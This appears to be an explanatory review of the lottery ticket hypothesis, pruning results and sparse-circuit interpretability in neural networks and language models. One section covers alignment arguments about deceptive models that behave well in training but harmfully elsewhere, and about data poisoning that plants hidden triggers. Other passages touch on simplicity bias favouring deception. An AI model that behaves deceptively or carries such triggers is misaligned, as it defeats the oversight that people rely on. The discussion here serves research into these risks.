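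Some researchers prefer a different explanation of why large networks train well. They think extra neurons turn dead ends into points that training can leave. Suppose a small network is stuck where any small change to its weights raises the error, and one neuron is then replaced with two copies that split its outgoing weight. The network still computes the same function, but the copies' weights can now diverge, and this usually opens up a direction in which the error falls.

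In their example, a three-neuron student got stuck while learning to copy a four-neuron teacher. They restarted training from the same weights, but with one neuron split in two. Training slowed at about the same error, then continued to the teacher's solution.

The mathematics behind this goes back to 2000 and doesn't assume, as Pinson does, that the starting weights are tiny and that each neuron keeps responding to the same examples. It shows that ways out exist, but not how quickly SGD finds them in a network of practical size, and Martinelli and colleagues don't try to explain why large networks do well on new data. Both explanations could be partly right, and neither requires a subnetwork that already works at the start.

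### Circuits with several parts

Neel Nanda, who studies what the parts of trained networks compute, used the conjecture to explain a different puzzle in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, learn a circuit that continues repeated text. If the name "Dursley" appeared earlier and the text has reached "D" again, the circuit predicts "urs". It needs two attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. The first records, at each position, which piece of text came just before. The second uses those records to find what followed the earlier "D".

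In one of Nanda's experiments, the text was random apart from one repeated stretch, so neither head could reduce the error without the other. SGD should therefore have built neither, yet the network learned the circuit. Nanda's explanation, which he calls speculative, is that some random heads already do the job badly. A head that attends equally to all earlier text picks up a little information about the previous piece. This makes a crude version of the second head slightly useful, so improving the first head now reduces the error. Each improvement strengthens the gradient for the other head, so the ability can appear suddenly.

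*Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* notes that this explanation relies on the conjecture, because it needs SGD to find and reinforce the useful parts. A commenter asked Nanda how this differs from SGD finding the circuit by chance. Nanda agreed that it is hard to distinguish a ticket present at initialization from one that SGD finds in the first 200 steps.

His favourite evidence comes from networks that learn clock arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after reaching a maximum. A trained network represents the numbers as points on a circle, and the untrained network's points already look fairly circular when plotted along the same two axes. But the task has many equivalent solutions (56 in the network that Nanda studied), so the starting weights may only influence which one the network learns. That would be closer to Pinson's race than to SGD finding a circuit that already works.

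### Whether deception could be there from the start

Alignment researchers took up the conjecture because of its possible implications for deceptive systems, meaning systems that behave well in training but harmfully in some other situations. Some proposals for preventing deception assume that the network isn't deceptive at first and try to ensure that no training step makes it deceptive. If training mostly selects from what is already in the network, that assumption could be false.

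The argument draws on Wentworth's replacement for the lottery ticket picture, which drops subnetworks altogether. Write f(x, θ) for the network's output on input x with weights θ, and θ₀ for the starting weights. If training changes the weights by only a small amount Δθ, then

f(x, θ₀ + Δθ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + Δθ · ∂f/∂θ(x, θ₀).

The last factor, how fast the output changes with each weight, depends only on the input and the starting weights. Each choice of Δθ gives a different function of x. These functions are the new tickets, and together they make up what Wentworth calls the parameter tangent space. Training then means finding a Δθ that gives the right output for every training example. A large network has many such solutions, and Wentworth, citing work by Mingard and colleagues, says SGD effectively picks one at random.

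Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, saw a possible problem for safety here. *Parsing Abram on Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* summarizes his concern, which works like this:

1. Suppose a network learns from some dataset. By cleverly altering the data, one could probably train it to do almost the same thing on the original examples but something harmful on others. Data-poisoning attacks, which plant hidden triggers in a network, make this plausible.
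2. If training only selects among tickets that were there at the start, the harmful ticket must have been there too.
3. The harmful ticket does as well on the original data as a harmless one, so ordinary training has no reason to reject it.
4. Methods that work only if the network starts out free of deception therefore can't take this for granted.

Demski first offered this as an argument against one version of the lottery ticket hypothesis, because the conclusion seemed silly, but later became less sure that it was. A commenter on the summary made the stronger claim that we should expect deception if SGD picks at random among tickets that fit the data and deceptive tickets outnumber the others. The commenter didn't explain why deceptive tickets would be more common.

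Deceptive tickets might well be less common than harmless ones, which could then dominate the network's behaviour. Demski accepted that this could rescue a particular safety method if the mathematics worked out. The altered data might also create the deception, just as brainwashing might make someone who wasn't dangerous before attack people on hearing a code word. Demski agreed that this possibility fits the original hypothesis, in which a ticket still has to be trained. He thought it fitted the tangent-space version less well, because the tickets in that version are complete functions from the start.

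Another reply was that a rock also "contains" deceptive agents, if one is free to pick out any computation from what happens inside it. This is close to Wentworth's own objection to masks, and it also applies to his tangent space, because the starting network doesn't compute a function that appears only after someone chooses the right Δθ. A network might also have to be fairly good at deception before it gains anything from deceiving, in which case a faint initial tendency might disappear during training.

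The biggest problem is that the linear approximation describes many real networks poorly. If it held throughout training, averaging two sets of weights that both fit the training data would give weights that also fit. But Frankle and colleagues trained copies of their larger image classifiers from the same starting weights and found high error barriers between them, so those networks must have moved well beyond the region where the approximation holds.

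The race between neurons that Pinson describes also depends on weights changing direction and growing a lot. Larger starting weights bring a network closer to the linear case, and in Pinson's experiments they made neurons less likely to line up with their targets. So the clearest examples of SGD favouring some neurons over others come from networks that Wentworth's approximation doesn't describe. The second step of Demski's argument has little support for such networks, although they could still become deceptive during training.

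## Whether learned solutions are simple and sit in subnetworks

Even if training doesn't select a subnetwork that already works, it might still favour simple solutions, and a trained network might keep each of its abilities in a small, identifiable part. Researchers have cited pruning results in support of both ideas. Pruning often improves accuracy, but longer training can account for much of the gain. The clearest examples of small, identifiable parts come from networks that researchers trained to be sparse, which are very different from ordinary networks.

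### Why accuracy rises and then falls

Pruning raised LeNet's accuracy most, by just over 0.3 percentage points, when 13.5% of its weights remained. Further pruning erased the gain. With enough training steps, nearly all of the pruned networks classified every training image correctly, so the better ones had an advantage only on new images. Frankle and Carbin called the rise and fall in accuracy an "Occam's Hill", after the principle of preferring simpler explanations. On this reading, the full network is complex enough to overfit, and the sparsest networks are too simple for the task. Frankle and Carbin suggested that large networks "might explicitly contain simpler representations".

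If training tends to find those simpler representations, it has an inductive bias towards simplicity, meaning that it favors simple solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. In 2019 Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, suggested that winning tickets might explain double descent, in which a network's error on new data falls as the network gets larger, then rises, then falls again. Windows on Theory's *Deep Double Descent* (2019) places the peak near the size at which a network can only just fit its training set. Hubinger guessed that SGD has to use the whole network at that size, which hurts performance on new data, but can use just the winning tickets in a larger network.

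Hubinger described this as speculation. It mattered to him because he thought a strong bias towards simple solutions might also favour systems that deceive or that pursue a simple stand-in for the intended goal.

*Sparse Double Descent* (He, Xie and colleagues, 2022) found that when many training labels are wrong, pruning can lower test accuracy before raising it. The researchers gave wrong labels to at least 20% of the training images, then pruned iteratively and reset the surviving weights to near their starting values. Light pruning made little difference. Further pruning lowered test accuracy, even though the network could still fit its training labels, including the wrong ones. With still more pruning, accuracy rose substantially before finally collapsing.

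The dip is some evidence against Hubinger's guess. If the full network did well because of a winning ticket, and its other weights had no effect, deleting some of those other weights should have done no harm. The pruning may have removed some of the ticket's weights too, but the remaining weights could still fit the training data.

In another test, He and colleagues took a heavily pruned ResNet-18, restored its deleted weights at zero, and continued training at a low learning rate. SGD moved the network away from the sparse solution it started from, and the network overfitted badly. This was a harsh test because 40% of the labels were wrong, and memorizing them can greatly reduce training loss.

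### Longer training and fewer weights

Iterative pruning removes weights, but it also trains the network many more times. In *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) separated these two effects with two controls. In the first, they trained the full network for as long as the pruned one, with the same learning-rate schedule, but removed no weights. In the second, they trained a series of narrower networks for the usual time, each 80% as wide as the one before. The table compares both controls with the best pruned network.

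| Control | Correct labels | Some labels randomly changed |
|---|---|---|
| Full network, longer training | as good as pruning, or better | worse than pruning in 9 of 13 tests, by up to 34.2 percentage points |
| Narrower network, usual training | worse than pruning in 4 of 5 tests | at most 2.1 points worse than pruning |

With correct labels, longer training was enough to match pruning. On VGG-16, it did as well as every pruned network that kept more than 1% of its weights. Jin and colleagues found that networks pruned to the best level fitted their training data better than the original network did. The improvement was greatest on the examples that most influence what the network learns.

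Pruning VGG-16 improved test accuracy by 5.2 points when 15% of the labels were wrong and by 34.6 points when 60% were. The full network had memorized the wrong labels almost as well as the right ones, with a training loss only 0.03 to 0.13 higher on the mislabelled images. The best pruned networks had learned most of the real pattern but less of the noise, and their loss was 1.38 to 2.97 higher on the mislabelled images.

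Better accuracy after pruning is not good evidence that SGD prefers simple solutions. Where removing weights helped, the person pruning the network imposed the limit on its size, and without that limit the full network memorized the noise.

This doesn't fully explain the 2019 hill. In their main experiments, Jin and colleagues let the surviving weights keep their trained values and restarted only the learning-rate schedule. Frankle and Carbin reset the weights each round, so earlier training could help their tickets only through the mask. The cause of LeNet's 0.3-point gain is still unknown.

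A ticket is also less simple than its number of weights suggests, because a full description has to include the mask. At 3.6% density, specifying which of LeNet's weights survive takes about 59,500 bits, or roughly six per surviving weight. That is still far less than the 8.5 million bits needed to store all 266,200 weights at 32 bits each. The ticket is a much shorter description of a digit classifier, but the full network may have learned a different one.

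### Why a ticket is not a circuit

Researchers who study the inner workings of trained networks look for circuits, the parts responsible for particular behaviours. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) gives a two-part test for a circuit. The circuit should still perform the behaviour when the rest of the network is removed, and the network should fail at the behaviour when only the circuit is removed.

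A winning ticket doesn't have to pass either part, since it only has to be able to learn the task when trained on its own. Wentworth's point about input from the rest of the network also applies. If a ReLU neuron receives +2 through the ticket's weights and −3 through the others, it outputs 0 in the full network and 2 in the ticket, which changes the input to every later layer. So there may be no neuron in the full network that outputs what the ticket would compute.

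Tickets are also usually too broad to help locate a specific ability. LeNet's ticket classifies all ten digits, so finding it doesn't help identify the part that recognizes sevens.

Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, built a task with on/off inputs, in which some groups of four inputs count as clauses. The right answer is "yes" when all four inputs in at least one clause are on. A first layer C₀ mixes the inputs, so the next layer's weights, W₁, look like noise. But the product C₁ = W₁C₀ shows how strongly each hidden neuron responds to each original input. For example, a neuron with positive entries for all four inputs in a clause works as a detector for that clause.

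They trained the network, made a mask from the largest 25% of the weights in W₁, and tested it in several ways. These are the accuracies from one representative run:

| Weights kept in W₁ | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All, with trained values | 0.978 |
| Largest 25%, with trained values | 0.725 |
| The same 25%, with starting values and no training | 0.856 |
| The same 25%, retrained from their starting values | 0.963 |

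The 25% of weights that learned well alone were a good ticket but not a good circuit. They did poorly when cut out of the trained network because their trained values had come to depend on the deleted weights. The untrained weights did better because each entry in C₁ is a sum over a whole row of W₁. Deleting part of a row changes every entry computed from it, and here the change produced many more of the useful patterns. Applying the mask therefore achieved part of what training does, as it does in the untrained subnetworks that other researchers have found.

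After retraining, the same kinds of clause pattern often came back on different neurons. In the run above, training moved one pattern from a neuron that would have ended up with four to a less crowded one. In a separate experiment with 32 hidden neurons and half of W₁ removed, the ticket recovered 53% of the dense network's patterns on the same neurons, compared with 20% for a random mask of the same size. The ticket's accuracy was 0.767, close to the dense network's 0.771, so its accuracy didn't depend on the other patterns being on their original neurons.

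This gives the lottery ticket conjecture modest support. Before training, 67% of the places where the dense network would later have a pattern were already within one wrong sign of it under the ticket's mask, compared with 46% under the random mask. The two masks had almost the same number of near-patterns overall, but more of the ticket's were in those places. Bebchuk and Shavit call these near-patterns precursors, though many promising ones on crowded neurons did not become patterns during SGD. They limit their claims to small networks that compute Boolean formulas. If larger networks behave similarly, retraining one could make a record of which neurons hold a feature out of date.

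### Tickets and abilities in language models

Carbin co-authored two studies that bear on whether different abilities in language models are located in separate places. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*, Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020) looked for tickets in BERT, a language model with 110 million weights that learned by filling in missing words. They started from the pre-trained weights and pruned while training on tasks such as answering questions or judging whether one sentence follows from another.

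"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks" reports tickets with between 10% and 60% of the weights left, depending on the task. On MNLI, a sentence-judging task, a ticket with 30% of the weights scored 82.6%, compared with 82.4% for the full model. A random mask on the same pre-trained weights scored 67.5%, and the ticket's mask with new random weights scored 61.0%. Matching the full model means little on WNLI, a very small dataset, because the full model scored only 54.9% there and a randomly pruned one scored 53.5%.

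If each task used its own part of BERT, a mask made for one task should fail on the others. Chen and colleagues tested this with masks that kept 30% of the weights. Only three of the eleven tasks produced a mask that matched the performance of other tasks' own masks on more than two of those tasks. The best mask came from the missing-word task BERT was originally trained on, and it matched the task-specific masks in every case.

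That is weaker evidence for task-specific locations than it looks. Masks for different tasks shared a large fraction of their deleted weights. Transfer seemed to depend on how much training data a task had, and there was no sign that masks transferred better between similar tasks. A mask from a small dataset may be a noisy estimate of which weights are useful in general. When Chen and colleagues allowed a performance drop of 2.5 percentage points, seven of the eleven masks worked on at least half of the tasks.

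Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, compared two abilities. One was recalling facts from training, and the other was using information in the prompt, which they call in-context learning. They pruned models with up to 33 billion weights in a single step, without retraining, and recorded how much they could remove before accuracy fell by 5% of its original value:

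| Task | Share of weights removed |
|---|---|
| Trivia questions, answered from memory | 30% |
| Trivia questions, with supporting text in the prompt | 50% |
| Questions with a made-up answer in the prompt that contradicts the real one | 70% |
| Learning a simple classification rule from examples in the prompt | 60% |

Jin and colleagues conclude that a "remarkably small set of weights" is responsible for in-context learning, and that pruning might help isolate the neurons behind particular abilities. Calling the set small is generous, since removing 60% of the weights from a 30-billion-weight model leaves about 12 billion.

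In the same study, fact recall also suffered first in dense models that were smaller from the start. Nothing had been cut out of those models, so the difference can't come from deleting the place where facts were stored. Facts may instead take up more capacity, because a model has to store each one, while a general method for reading the prompt works for any text. To show that in-context learning has a location, one would have to delete the weights thought responsible and check that it fails while fact recall mostly survives.

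### Networks trained to be sparse

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained networks that would be likely to contain small circuits, instead of searching for such circuits in an ordinary network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A lottery ticket trains with a fixed mask, but in these models the set of nonzero weights could change throughout training.

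They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes (neurons and similar units) that could still do it with every other node held at its average value. These sets, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those they found in dense models that predicted code equally well. Deleting just the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

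One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, and works as follows:

1. One neuron in the first layer detects any opening quotation mark. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Several layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text.
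3. The model predicts the matching mark.

Another circuit, with seven nodes and four connections, determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over the text so far, and checks whether the average is high enough to mean a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This correct prediction about new inputs is good evidence that the researchers understood the circuit.

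Some of the circuits are less tidy. The circuit that tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string was harder to explain in full. In the more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable ability. For a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Larger models ease this tradeoff, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained.

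The training method behind these results penalizes spreading a task over many connections, and ordinary training doesn't, so the results don't show that an ordinary network keeps its abilities in small circuits. The dense models did contain circuits for the same tasks, but those circuits were much larger. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found a similar contrast for individual weights. Many of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually. This wasn't true of dense models, where one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

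Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activity in each layer of one model into activity in the other. They showed the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The dense model evidently represents the type of mark in a way that can be changed through the bridge, but it might still process that information through a very different circuit.

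Gao and colleagues propose using bridges to study one narrow but important behaviour in a large model, such as deception or refusal, because explaining the whole model would take too many resources. Commenting on leogao's forum post about the work (2025), the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to "the high-level goals and principles used to make important decisions", which presumably involve far more than two neurons. Gao and colleagues accept in their paper that the circuits for complex behaviour would be extremely large, and that capable models might do some things in ways that can't be described simply.
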